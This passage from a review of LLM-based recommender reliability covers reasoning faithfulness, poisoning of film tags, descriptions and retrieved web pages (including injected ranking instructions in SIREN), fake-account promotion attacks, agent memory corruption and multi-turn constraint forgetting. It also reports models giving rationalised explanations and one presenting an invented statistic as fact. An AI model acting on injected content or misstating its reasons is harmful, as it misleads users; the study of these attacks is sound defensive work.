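de Zarzà and colleagues conclude that within each family, larger models tend to be less robust. Their results are more mixed. The smaller model had the lower mean change in two of the three families, but the larger one had more stable responses in two of the three. Size was a poor guide to stability, but these figures do not show that smaller models are steadier.

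The experiment ran each version only once, at a temperature of 0.7, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs. The percentages match whole numbers out of 152 (19 problems times eight versions), so they appear to include both the unchanged version and the one that alters the meaning. The scoring doesn't check the final answer, and a solution that ends in 21 metres could have almost the same embedding as one that ends in 12. Qwen3-30B was much more stable than Hermes-4-70B, but its solutions resembled the references less, so stability was not a sign of quality.

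*LGMT* (2026) avoids comparing texts by using formal logic to rewrite problems, then checking whether the model still gives the same answer about whether a conclusion follows. It tested six LLMs on 3,091 groups of problems and also found inconsistency, especially when the rewriting changed the symbols or the conclusion. Both studies are evidence that rewording can disturb reasoning, but their failure rates should not be applied to recommenders, where several films may be equally good answers.

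### Changing the reason and watching the ranking

Suppose a model writes that a subscriber likes chase scenes and then ranks *The Fugitive* first. The explanation fits the ranking, but the model may have derived both separately from her viewing history, without the explanation affecting the ranking. Wang and colleagues describe a line of research that treats natural-language reasoning as a representation of the model's internal decision process, but reading the text cannot confirm that it is one.

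An intervention can test whether the sentence about chases influenced the ranking. The tester changes only that sentence and runs the ranking again. If the list changes by more than the noise floor, the sentence influenced it. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes the same procedure for agents, in which the tester replaces one reasoning step, reruns everything after it and compares the final answers.

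An explanation written after the ranking needs a different test, because editing it cannot change the ranking. *Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines* (2025) warns that such explanations may be rationalisations. The tester can instead change something the explanation cites, such as by removing *Memento* from the user's history, to see whether the ranking changes.

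*Reasoning with Evidence, Not Merely Rationales* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies interventions of this kind to a recommender for groceries, tools and Yelp businesses. An LLM first reads the user's purchases and reviews and writes short claims, such as "prefer comfort", that cite particular entries. Then, in a second pass, it recommends an item using only the claims and the cited entries, so it cannot bypass the claims by going back to the full history.

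They tested each link separately. For grounding, they hid a cited entry, then a comparable uncited one, and checked whether hiding the cited entry lowered the claim's probability more. For influence, they deleted a claim but kept the cited entries, and checked whether the correct item's lead over its strongest competitor shrank. The table shows how often claims passed each test, with and without training that rewarded the model for passing. A claim with no connection would pass about half the time.

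| Dataset | Grounding, without training | Grounding, with training | Influence, without training | Influence, with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery | 51.9% | 76.8% | 53.2% | 82.1% |
| Tools | 51.1% | 73.9% | 52.7% | 80.3% |
| Yelp | 50.9% | 67.4% | 51.8% | 72.6% |

Without the extra training, the model produced tidy claims with citations, but the claims depended little on the cited entries and had little influence on the ranking. The model was still more accurate than one that recommended directly from the full history (NDCG@10 on groceries of 0.0344 versus 0.0317). The improvement may have come from narrowing the history to a few relevant entries, so the higher accuracy is not evidence that the stated reasons influenced the recommendations.

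Hou and colleagues also changed the layout of the claims without changing their meaning. In the untrained model, this moved the grocery item's lead by an average of 0.041 in either direction, while deleting a claim reduced the lead by an average of 0.018. These averages are not strictly comparable, because the first ignores direction, while gains and losses cancel in the second. After training, changing the layout moved the lead by an average of 0.019, and deleting a claim reduced it by an average of 0.244, so sensitivity to formatting alone does not explain the trained model's response to a missing claim.

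The high pass rates do not show that the claims described users correctly, because training rewarded the model for passing these tests. The training data averaged only 1.0 to 1.2 claims per user, so deleting one often leaves an empty list, which is a more drastic change than a new layout. The test also measures the item's lead over a sample of competitors and does not compare the lists a user would see. One caption in the preprint refers to experiments not yet completed, so the figures may be provisional.

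A preference summary can also pass a check on its content without improving the ranking. In *ReflectRec*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave an LLM only its own summary of a user's tastes and asked it to pick the user's past films out of 50 candidates. If the LLM found fewer than 40% of them, the system rewrote the summary up to twice and kept the version that recovered the most. For the 116 film users with summaries this weak, rewriting raised the hit rate by an average of 2.5 percentage points (about three users) over eight repeats. In a separate single run limited to the 32 weakest summaries, the hit rate fell by 9.4 points, again three users.

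Kim and colleagues also give the ranker the original history, so the ranker may make little use of the summary. They report how accuracy changes, but not how the recommended lists change. *Reason4Rec* (2025) is similarly limited because it removes its summary and reasoning steps one at a time but measures only the error in predicted ratings.

An unchanged list is harder to interpret than a changed one, because the deleted claim may have repeated another, or the top film may have been too far ahead for one claim to matter. *Breaking the Chain* (2026), which tests models on tasks other than recommendation, points out that a model may not follow an edited step that conflicts with the original input, because it may treat the conflict as an inconsistency in the prompt. If a tester changes the summary to "loves gore" but leaves the subscriber's own words, "nothing gory", in the prompt, a good recommender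 should keep gory films off the list.

*Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers cut short, corrupted or paraphrased the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models. The reasoning's effect on the answer varied substantially by task. The same may be true of recommenders, so one whose reasoning influences its grocery rankings would need a separate test on films.

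## Faulty or manipulated retrieved text

A language model that reasons well can still rank a film badly if the catalogue describes it wrongly. Most of the text in a recommender's prompt comes from sources outside the model, such as a catalogue, a viewing history, a web page or an agent's memory. Retrieval corruption means that some of this material is missing, irrelevant, false or manipulated.

### Two routes to a bad list

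Faulty or manipulated text can make recommendations worse by changing which items or passages the retriever selects. It can also make them worse when the retriever selects the same material, by changing how the LLM interprets it.

| Fault | Retrieval route | Reading route |
|---|---|---|
| A relevant item or its description is missing | The item never becomes a candidate | The model has to guess from the title |
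| Irrelevant items get in | They take places from better candidates | They lengthen the prompt and can change how the model ranks the rest |
| An attribute is stale or false | A search or filter wrongly excludes or includes the item | The model ranks the item by the wrong attribute |
| The user's history contains noise | The retriever looks for items like an accidental click | The model infers a taste the user does not have |
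| Someone has manipulated a description | The item matches more searches | The model treats an unsupported claim as fact |
| An agent's memory is wrong | The agent searches for the wrong thing | The model ranks good results by a false preference |

Most of these faults can occur without an attacker, but the experiments below mainly study deliberate manipulation. Their failure rates should not be applied to ordinary catalogue errors, because an attacker looks for changes that do damage, while a missing tag is harmful only if it matters to someone's request.

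### One wrong field in a product record

Suppose an outdoor shop stocks a hiking jacket that its maker redesigned last year. The new version is waterproof, but nobody has updated the shop's record.

| Field | Shop's record | Actual product |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Ridge hiking jacket | Ridge hiking jacket |
| Price | £120 | £120 |
| Waterproof | No | Yes |

A customer asks for "a waterproof jacket for hiking", and the shop has a suitable one whose record wrongly contains "Waterproof: No". If the shop's retriever filters on the waterproof field, it leaves the jacket out, and the LLM never receives the record. If the retriever picks candidates from past purchases instead, as SASRec does, the jacket may reach the LLM, which then ranks it near the bottom because of the error. Either way, the customer doesn't see the jacket. If it was the hidden item in a test, NDCG@10 is zero in both cases.

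Correcting the field in the prompt fixes the reading route but doesn't restore a jacket that the filter has already removed. The two routes can also act together. A retriever that compares embeddings might move the jacket from 20th to 45th among 50 candidates, and the LLM might then rank it even lower.

### Changing the tags on films

In *Poison-RAG*, Nazary, Deldjoo and di Noia (2025) tested a recommender that retrieves films by comparing text embeddings and then reranks them with an LLM. They used MovieLens data on 365 users and 3,079 films. The attacker could see the recommendations but not the system's internals, and could change only the films' tags, not their titles or genres. The attacker aimed to demote popular films and promote unpopular ones.

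They compared two ways of choosing tags. One picked tags separately for each film, choosing ones that fitted the film but were typical of films in the opposite popularity group. The other drew the tags for every film from a single shared pool. Because about 70% of the films had no tags, they also ran both attacks on an expanded catalogue, with extra tags taken from descriptions written by GPT-3.5. The table shows the hit rate for popular films when the attacker changed one tag per film.

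| Catalogue and attack | Before reranking | After reranking |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no attack | 32.3% | 27.1% |
| Original, individually chosen tags | 30.2% | 25.5% |
| Original, shared tags | 40.1% | 35.9% |
| Expanded, no attack | 37.5% | 35.9% |
| Expanded, individually chosen tags | 19.8% | 17.2% |
| Expanded, shared tags | 20.3% | 18.2% |

On the original catalogue, individually chosen tags demoted popular films only slightly, lowering their hit rate from 27.1% to 25.5%. The rates match whole numbers out of 192, so the drop is probably three hits. Shared tags made popular films more prominent instead. Attempts to promote unpopular films also failed. With individually chosen tags, their hit rate after reranking fell from 7.6% to 3.0%.

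Nazary and colleagues describe the expanded catalogue as a partial defence because results for moderately popular films held steady or improved. But it looks more like a weakness for popular films, whose hit rate fell by about half under both attacks, including the one that had backfired on the original catalogue.

The table's results from before and after reranking also indicate that most of the damage came through retrieval. With individually chosen tags on the expanded catalogue, the hit rate had already fallen from 37.5% to 19.8% before the LLM reranked the results. The reranker then kept 87% of the remaining hits, compared with 96% without the attack. The experiment had no control with randomly chosen tags, so part of the loss might have occurred with any change to the tags.

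### Rewriting a tenth of a description

*Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems* (Nazary, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2025) tested changes to film descriptions rather than tags, again on MovieLens. The attacker, who might be the film's provider, could rewrite the descriptions of chosen films and wait for the system to index them again. An LLM did the rewriting, with instructions to change no more than about 10% of the text and keep its meaning similar. It added emotional wording, phrases borrowed from films in the opposite popularity group, or both.

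The retriever selected 50 films, and the final list had 20. The table gives the average rank of the targeted films when the rewrite combined both methods and an LLM had written the user profile. Lower numbers are nearer the top, so promotion should reduce the number and demotion should increase it.

| Aim and stage | OpenAI model, before and after | Sentence Transformer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
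| Promote, retrieved films | 31.5 → 25.2 | 21.0 → 32.2 |
| Promote, final list | 7.0 → 4.7 | 5.3 → 7.5 |
| Demote, retrieved films | 25.6 → 20.6 | 27.0 → 25.9 |
| Demote, final list | 5.7 → 5.4 | 5.0 → 4.4 |

Promotion moved the targeted films up in eight of nine comparisons when the OpenAI model turned the text into embeddings, but in one of nine when Sentence Transformer did. The comparisons covered all three kinds of rewriting, both stages and both ways of building a user profile.

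In 16 of the 18 demotion comparisons that Nazary and colleagues report, the popular films moved towards the top. This appears to contradict their conclusion that the rewrites can also demote such films.

Even the successful promotions are hard to interpret. The average ranks seem to include only lists in which the film appeared, because an unpopular film would otherwise average far below 32nd in a catalogue of this size. If so, a film could improve its average rank while appearing on fewer lists. Some averages, including one of exactly 1.00, also seem to come from very few lists. The study reports no neutral rewrite of the same length, which would have shown how much the ranks move when someone changes a description without trying to promote or demote the film.

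### Why average accuracy can miss a promoted item

A promoted film takes one place on a list, and the films below it each move down by one. Suppose that 2% of users have their hidden film at each of the first ten ranks, so HR@10 is 20% and mean NDCG@10 is 0.0909. An attacker then gets a film into fifth place for a tenth of all users. If those users are typical and the promoted film is not their hidden film, the average falls by

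0.1 × 0.02 × 1/log₂(6) = 0.0008.

Mean NDCG is now 0.0901, a change that most tests could not distinguish from noise. But the target-item hit rate has risen from 0% to 10%. On a service with a million subscribers, that would put a film on 100,000 people's recommendation lists through manipulation.

The small rewrites had a larger effect on accuracy than this, perhaps because they changed many films at once. Nazary and colleagues report that recall and NDCG typically fell by no more than a few percentage points. That is correct in absolute terms, but recall started low, and its largest relative fall was 24%, from 0.0972 to 0.0740. Some of this may be noise, since the paper reports different recall for the same system without any attack in its promotion results (0.0853) and its demotion results (0.0972).

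A target-item metric detects a promotion that the average misses, but it doesn't show whether the promotion occurs in the retriever or the reranker because, like NDCG, it measures their combined effect. A hit rate of 10% for a promoted film could mean that the retriever selects it for 10% of users and the reranker always ranks it highly, or that the retriever selects it for everyone and the reranker ranks it highly for 10% of them. Recording which candidates the retriever selects distinguishes these cases. Replacing the film's text at one stage at a time can then test whether the text caused the promotion at that stage.

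### Editing a page the model already has

Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, tested whether editing the text of a retrieved page changes a model's recommendations. They asked two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, to recommend restaurants, wildlife tours, hotels and vegan pizza places in particular cities. After each model searched the live web, they saved the pages it found, edited one that already mentioned a chosen business, and gave the model the whole set again in the same order. This kept retrieval fixed, so any effect had to come from the edited page's content.

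The simulated attacker could edit that one page, adding false claims if necessary, and see the resulting ranking. It had no access to the model's parameters or instructions, or to the search engine. In six of the eight combinations of question and model, the edited page was an independent blog or guide, which a business would not normally control. In the other two, it was the business's own site.

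An LLM proposed the edits and had up to 20 attempts to get the business into first place. On two of the questions, Caville and colleagues tested 23 techniques, which succeeded in 28 of 46 trials on Haiku and 12 of 46 on Sonnet. On the other two questions, they tested only eight techniques that had worked well, and these succeeded in 22 of 32 trials. The overall success rate was 50%, but that figure combines trials of all the techniques with trials of only those that had worked well.

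Someone who makes 20 attempts may succeed once by luck, so controls are needed. In 160 runs with the unedited pages, 20 for each combination, the business never came first. When each of the 62 successful edits was repeated ten times in new sessions, the business came first in 94% of runs on Haiku and 58% on Sonnet. Luck therefore explains little of the effect on Haiku, although Sonnet's rankings were less repeatable.

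When the edit was in the page's visible text, claims about the business's quality or ranking succeeded in 10 of 12 trials, while instructions telling the model how to rank succeeded in 2 of 12. Sonnet sometimes detected such instructions and identified the page they came from. In one run, Sonnet's answer attributed an invented statistic to the business while the business was in second place. When the business reached first place, the answer stated the statistic as fact, so a traveller could not tell that it came from the business.

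The experiment does not show how often such an attack would work on a live service, where the search engine might rank the edited page lower or not return it. All eight combinations used models from one provider, and success rates varied widely between them. The results show how easily a page can influence a ranking, but not how much that influence depends on lying, because the researchers did not test whether truthful edits would have worked as well.

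Other attackers can use both routes and the training data. In *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier studies for assuming that the attacker can see the model or its prompt. Their attacker sees neither, but can query the recommender a limited number of times, see some of the interaction data and create fake accounts. They report that this attacker, by combining altered descriptions with fake histories, promoted unpopular items more effectively than earlier attacks did, so hiding the prompt is not enough protection.

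### Cleaning a user's history

A subscriber's history can mislead a recommender even if every film record is correct, for example if she clicked on a sensational title and stopped watching after a minute. *Retrieval-Augmented Purifier for Robust LLM-Empowered Recommendation* (Ning, Fan and Li, 2025) proposes RETURN, a method that looks for items that don't belong in the history. It corrects the history at the time of the request and leaves the LLM unchanged.

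RETURN compares the history with those of many other users. Let C(a, b, g) be the number of times items a and b appear g places apart in the reference histories. The score of item a is

A(a) = Σ [C(a, b, g) / Σ C(a, c, g)],

where the outer sum covers every other item b in the user's history, g is the distance between a and b there, and the inner sum covers every item c in the catalogue. Suppose the subscriber watched the children's film *Frozen* straight after *Zodiac*. If *Frozen* has 1,000 immediate neighbours in the reference histories and *Zodiac* accounts for two of them, the pair adds only 0.002 to the score of *Frozen*. A low total makes an item suspect.

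RETURN then picks a few of the lowest-scoring items. It deletes those with a score of zero and replaces the others with items that often appear with the rest of the history. Since nobody knows how many items are wrong, it makes ten cleaned versions that change different numbers of items, gets recommendations for each, and combines them by a vote.

Ning and colleagues tested RETURN mainly on P5, a recommender that represents items by numbers assigned sequentially or at random. An automated attacker added up to three items to each history, chosen to do the most harm. The table gives HR@5 on films.

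| History and defence | Sequential numbers | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, no defence | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| Attacked, no defence | 0.065 | 0.042 |
| Attacked, three random items deleted | 0.097 | 0.043 |
| Attacked, RETURN | 0.138 | 0.093 |
| Clean, RETURN | 0.168 | 0.094 |

With sequential numbers, RETURN recovered half of the lost accuracy. HR@5 was only 0.075 when the method used random connections between items instead of co-occurrence data, so the co-occurrence data contributed most of the recovery. Telling the model to ignore noise in the history did not help.

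The last row shows that RETURN lost about a fifth of the hits on clean histories with sequential numbers, although Ning and colleagues write that it can almost maintain accuracy on such histories. It lowered accuracy by an average of 0.044 on clean histories and raised it by 0.074 on attacked ones, so using RETURN for everyone would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 37% of histories had been attacked. With random numbers the threshold is about 18%. A service with fewer attacked histories would do better to apply RETURN only to histories that other evidence makes suspicious.

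The tests of RETURN also covered music and shopping data. On music, adding randomly chosen items, which is closer to accidental clicks, lowered HR@5 only from 0.040 to 0.038, leaving little damage for RETURN to repair. Removing 15% of the reference data eliminated most of RETURN's benefit against the stronger attack. The shopping results for clean histories are identical to those from another experiment in the same paper, possibly because of a copying error, so the film results are a safer guide.

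### What the checks can miss

RETURN has particular trouble with genuine but unusual tastes. If only five people in the reference data watched an obscure documentary, it has at most ten immediate neighbours in that data, and the subscriber's other films may not be among them. The documentary can then score zero and RETURN may delete it, even though a rare choice can reveal more about someone's taste than another popular thriller. Average accuracy alone would not show whether users with unusual tastes account for most of the lost accuracy.

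Filters for manipulated text have a similar problem. Wang and colleagues describe one detector that uses an LLM to judge whether another LLM has altered part of an item's description, and another that learns from examples of manipulated titles. But honest sellers also use LLMs to write descriptions, so a detector may flag their records too. Suppose 100 of a catalogue's 10,000 records are manipulated, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It would flag 90 manipulated records and 495 honest ones, so most of the items removed by the filter would be honest. A filter that looks for hidden text or embedded commands would raise fewer of these false alarms, but it would miss the plain claims that worked best in SIREN.

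Source checks establish who wrote something, not whether it is true. A hotel, for example, can exaggerate on its own website. An operator can give less weight to claims that businesses make about themselves, but this also penalises honest newcomers that nobody else has written about yet.

Caville and colleagues suggest combining source checks with cross-checking, so that a claim on one page counts for less when independent sources do not support it. They did not test this defence. It should stop some false claims, but sources that look independent may have copied from each other, and a majority can be out of date. If ten shops still list the old version of the hiking jacket and only the maker's page describes the new one, a vote among the pages would select the old version. In such cases, the date and origin of each claim matter more than the number of pages that repeat it.

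Any trial of these defences therefore needs genuine but unusual records as well as manipulated ones. It should include a new product with a single source, a recently corrected fact and a user with an uncommon combination of tastes. Without these records, a defence could score well by removing everything unfamiliar.

### Corrupted memory

A manipulated description can have a lasting effect if an agent stores it in memory. *DrunkAgent* (2025) reports that an attacker could corrupt a recommender agent's memory by altering the descriptions of target items, without access to the system's internals. According to *MEMORY Wins All* (2026), systems supply memory to the model as trusted context, so the effect continues for as long as the entry remains. Correcting the original description would not remove that entry.

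The stored text can then affect what the agent searches for or how it ranks the results. If the memory wrongly contains "enjoys gory films", the agent may search for gory films, or it may retrieve a sensible set and rank the goriest first. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that many earlier attacks assumed direct access to the memory or the agent, but that an agent may also save corrupted material it receives through its ordinary tools.

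*Is it my preference?* (2026) describes an attack in which an agent reads a truthful post about one person's tastes and stores them in memory as someone else's. If a user's friend posts that he loves gory horror, the agent might record this as the user's own taste. Checking the post's accuracy or its author would not reveal the mistake, because the post is true and its author is known, so the memory entry has to record whose preference it is.

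Qian (2026), in *Visual Inception*, describes how manipulated photographs uploaded by users can later steer an agent's plans. The proposed defence cleans images before storage and then looks for anomalies in plans that depend on memory. Rejecting every surprising memory would be too strict, because people's tastes change. *CAPTURE* (2026) criticises existing memory systems for managing how much they store without checking whether an entry should have been written. If a subscriber has always avoided horror, a new entry recording that she enjoys it could come from an attack, a misattributed post or a horror film she loved last week.

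## Errors that carry over between turns

A recommender can store something false about a user by mishandling an ordinary conversation, even when no one is attacking it. A bad recommendation may then appear many turns after the message that caused it.

### A dessert, a budget and an allergy

Suppose a shopper asks a grocery service for a dessert for six people that costs no more than £20. In her second message she adds that one guest is allergic to nuts, and in her third she raises the limit to £30. The system suggests an almond tart, and she points out that almonds are nuts. At least five errors can occur in a conversation like this.

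| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| A question never asked | The system recommends the tart straight after the first message, without asking about dietary needs |
| A preference misunderstood | It records the allergy as a mild dislike, so nut desserts move down the list but stay on it |
| A constraint forgotten | By the fifth message, the stored request no longer mentions nuts |
| An outdated preference retained | It keeps leaving out everything over £20 |
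| A correction ignored | After her complaint, it suggests another dessert made with almonds |

Four of these errors can put an almond dessert on the list, and each needs a different fix. The effect of the outdated budget is harder to notice, because the shopper never sees the £25 cake she would have preferred.

### Rules a model can repeat but does not follow

When an almond dessert reappears, the model seems to have forgotten the allergy. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) tested seven LLMs for this kind of forgetting. Each conversation began with a standing rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and ran for up to 12 turns. Whenever an answer broke the rule, they used a copy of the conversation to ask the model to restate it.

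Of 875 answers, 79 failed, and in 70 of those (89%) the model could still state the rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 47 of the failures, but the proportion was similar without it (27 of 32). The true share of failures in which a model broke a rule it could state may be lower, because an answer also failed if it followed the rule but handled the latest request badly. GPT-5.4 was both the main judge and one of the models tested.

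*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) found the same pattern in research planning. Seven models wrote a study proposal under fixed constraints, then received requests such as "Make it more novel". The models could nearly always restate the constraints, which were still in the prompt, even when their proposals broke them. The measured rate of this mismatch depends heavily on the judge. For GPT-5.4's proposals, it was 8% when Claude Opus 4.6 scored them and 42% when GPT-5.4 did. Human raters found a clear violation in 8% of proposals written in one go and 37% of those written after repeated requests, so the effect is not just a product of LLM judging. A recommender may similarly exceed a shopper's £20 limit if she keeps asking for "something a bit more special".

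In Zhu and Yuan's tests, reminding the model of the rule fully repaired between 53% and 100% of the failures, depending on the model. But in a separate test where the user had changed or withdrawn the rule, an outdated reminder made the models enforce the old version in 74% of cases. Updating the stored rule reduced this to zero. A grocery service that repeats the shopper's constraints to the model at every turn must therefore change £20 to £30 when she does. For the allergy, it would be safer to remove every product whose record lists nuts before the model ranks anything, although this depends on the records being right.

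### Why 95% per turn need not mean 60% after ten

If each turn has a 95% chance of being error-free, and the turns are independent, the chance of ten error-free turns in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. This calculation is a useful warning, but its assumptions fail in real conversations in two ways.

Errors in a conversation can depend on each other, which per-turn accuracy doesn't show. Suppose 100 conversations have ten turns each, and 50 of the 1,000 turns are wrong, so accuracy is 95%. If the errors are independent, about 60 conversations are error-free. If each error falls in a different conversation, 50 are error-free, and if five conversations are wrong from start to finish, 95 are. Errors probably cluster in recommendation, because a forgotten allergy can affect every later list.

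The other is recovery. The 60% is the chance that nothing ever goes wrong, but the shopper may care more about whether the last list is right, and she can correct mistakes along the way. He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, use a formula that allows for this. If a is the chance of being right at one turn, e the chance that a right answer becomes wrong and r the chance that a wrong one becomes right, then

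a at the next turn = (1 − e) × a + r × (1 − a).

If a starts at 1, with e = 0.05 and no recovery, the chance of being right after ten turns is again 60%. With r = 0.3, it is 86% and stays there, because a settles at r/(e + r).

He and colleagues fitted this formula to models that were questioned repeatedly without any new information. After a model answered a multiple-choice question, they replied "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong" up to nine times. On mathematical word problems, "You are wrong" lowered GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy from 31.5% to as little as 19.1%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's from 41.0% to 29.1%. Repeating the question to Gemini nine times changed its accuracy by no more than 2.8 points, so most of the loss came from the challenge. On a very hard benchmark, GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy rose slightly, perhaps because a model that is nearly always wrong has few correct answers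 to abandon.

The formula tracked accuracy over the ten turns fairly well, but its long-run predictions are less certain. For Gemini under "Are you sure?", it predicts that accuracy will eventually fall to 25.8%, while the lowest accuracy in the ten turns was 36.4%. All these models are also old.

A recommender's responses to pushback need a different standard from answers on a mathematics test. The list should stay much the same when a user says "Think again", which adds no information, but it should change when she says "You are wrong", because that is evidence from the only person who knows what her guests can eat.

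Models may also recover less easily than a fixed r suggests. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) split complete instructions for tasks such as programming and mathematics into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and six tasks, average performance fell from about 90% with the complete instruction to 65%. When a single message contained all the pieces, performance was 95% of the original level, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Models tended to guess at missing details, answer too early and then rely on their own wrong answers.

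Repeating the user's earlier messages recovered part of the loss. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the full instruction and 59.1 with the pieces spread over turns. Restating everything revealed so far at each turn raised the lower score to 65.3. Restating it only once, at the end, raised that score to 76.6, but in a live service there is no way to tell in advance which turn will be the last. None of the tasks was recommendation, and newer models may do better. Translation, where each new sentence leaves the earlier ones unchanged, showed no such loss. Recommendation is closer to the tasks where scores fell, because one new fact can change the whole list.

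Even so, performance does not always fall with every turn. In Zhu and Yuan's experiment, the success rate was 91% at turn 3 and 90% at turn 12, though most of the models tested handled a single rule well throughout. *SEQUOR* (2026), which tests longer conversations built from real users' constraints, found that accuracy declined with length, and declined much more when users added several constraints over time.

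### Repeating the whole conversation

A tester can avoid modelling individual turns by running the entire task several times. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k for this purpose. It is the probability that all k independent attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over tasks. This measure suits a shopper with an allergic guest, who needs the recommender to succeed every time. The similar-looking pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which suits a programmer who can test several solutions and keep the best.

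If a task succeeds in c of n attempts, the estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from c. Suppose the grocery agent succeeds in three of four attempts. There are six pairs of attempts, and in three of them both succeed, so its pass^2 is 0.5. Its pass^4 is 0, because one attempt failed. Squaring the success rate would give 0.56 instead of 0.5. Raising an observed rate to a power overestimates pass^k on average, which is why Yao and colleagues count combinations.

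### τ-Rec

*τ-Rec* (Narasimhan and Narasimhan, 2026) applies pass^k to film recommendation. An agent talks to a user played by GPT-5 mini, searches a catalogue of 153 films and submits one. Every requirement, such as a running time of at most 120 minutes, concerns a fact in the catalogue, so a program can check the result without an LLM judge. The agent must also follow rules, such as not recommending a film the user has already watched and admitting when nothing fits.

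Each requirement has a tag that determines whether the user reveals it at the start, only in answer to a question, or never. The user rejects films that violate a requirement they never reveal. Narasimhan and Narasimhan ran 60 tasks four times each with nine configurations of six models. The table shows six of these configurations.

| Configuration | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, maximum reasoning | 0.571 | 0.461 | 0.350 |
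| DeepSeek V4 Flash, high reasoning | 0.560 | 0.461 | 0.383 |
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 0.551 | 0.450 | 0.350 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.537 | 0.433 | 0.350 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.138 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.271 | 0.181 | 0.117 |

The configuration with the best average score on a single attempt (pass^1) solved 57% of tasks by that measure and 35% on all four attempts (pass^4). The margin of error on pass^4 is ±10 to 13 percentage points, so the order of the top four configurations is weak evidence of which is better.

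If every task had the same 57.1% chance of success, pass^4 would be 0.571⁴, or 11%. The higher observed figure means the tasks differed in difficulty. At the other extreme, an agent that always solved the same 57% of the tasks and never the rest would have a pass^4 of 57%.

With four attempts per task, a pass^4 of 0.350 means that the agent succeeded every time on 21 of the 60 tasks. Combining this with pass^1 and pass^2 leaves between 13 and 17 tasks that never succeeded and between 22 and 26 with mixed results. The fall from 57% on pass^1 to 35% on pass^4 therefore comes entirely from the roughly 24 tasks with mixed results. If every task had had the same chance of success, about six would have succeeded every time and about two would never have succeeded. Running the agent again might succeed on a task with mixed results, but it would probably do little for the tasks that failed all four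 times.

Repeated attempts reveal this inconsistency but don't show where a conversation went wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-32B had almost the same pass^1, but Gemini ended 67% of its attempts without a recommendation, compared with 43% for Qwen. Qwen broke the rule about recommending only films on the user's streaming services in 21% of attempts, compared with 6% for Gemini. Some of the variation may come from the simulated user, which ran at temperature 1.0 and so changed its wording from one attempt to the next. The agents ran at temperature 0 where the models allowed it.

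### τ-Rec-Books

The best configuration in *τ-Rec* had a pass^1 of 0.865 when the user stated every requirement at the start and 0.283 when the user never stated some of them. The two groups contained different tasks, so the second may have been harder for other reasons. Narasimhan and Narasimhan (2026) removed this problem in *τ-Rec-Books* by writing 150 book requests in three versions each, which differ only in when the user reveals the requirements. The catalogue has 20,000 books, and the requirements concern genre, language, country and year of publication.

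A program with fixed rules plays the user. It answers questions about requirements it may reveal, and says "I'd rather not say" when asked about a field that has a hidden requirement. Before submitting a final recommendation, the agent can also propose a book, which the user accepts or rejects without giving a reason.

In one request, the user wanted a young adult science fiction book published no later than 2001, but would not reveal the "young adult" requirement. When a DeepSeek agent asked about the requirements, the user gave the date but refused to say more about genre. After 93 searches, the agent proposed *I, Robot*, which the user rejected. It then submitted *Fahrenheit 451* without proposing it first, and failed because the catalogue does not classify that novel as young adult.

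The table shows pass^1 on the 45 requests that had a valid answer and that every agent attempted. The agents used a search tool with filters for each field. The last two rows show simple scripts that don't use an LLM. One asks about every field, then proposes the most popular matching books until the user accepts one. The other does the same but also lists the possible hidden requirements and crosses out those that a rejected book would have met.

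| Agent | All stated at the start | Some revealed only if asked | Some never stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.000 | 0.967 | 0.358 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.367 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1.000 | 0.942 | 0.325 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.000 | 0.419 | 0.156 |
| Popularity script | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.622 |
| Elimination script | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.956 |

The four LLM agents scored 0.975, 0.756 and 0.283, averaged over this tool and a plain keyword search. Their pass^4 fell further, from 0.955 to 0.582 and 0.099. Changing the search tool had a much smaller effect, 7 points on average.

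When the user would reveal everything if asked, agents failed mainly by not asking. GPT-6.1 Sol, the only frontier model of the four, drew out none of the available facts in 40% to 49% of these conversations. It succeeded in all 101 conversations where it drew out every fact. Adding one sentence to the prompt, telling agents to ask about unstated requirements, raised GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate by 59 points on a subset of 18 requests and brought every agent's rate to at least 0.931. The model's low score under the original prompt therefore reflects its default behavior and is weak evidence of how well it can find books.

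Many successes also hid the same fault. Agents that drew out every available fact succeeded 98% of the time, but those that did not still succeeded 52% of the time, because popular books often met the requirements they had missed.

The requests with hidden requirements failed differently. In 78% of the failed conversations that had a valid answer, the agent submitted a book it had never proposed to the user. GPT-6.1 Sol did this in 415 of 416 such conversations. Most of these submissions followed a refusal to answer a question, which the agent should have taken as a sign that something was missing. Most of the other failures hit a time or turn limit.

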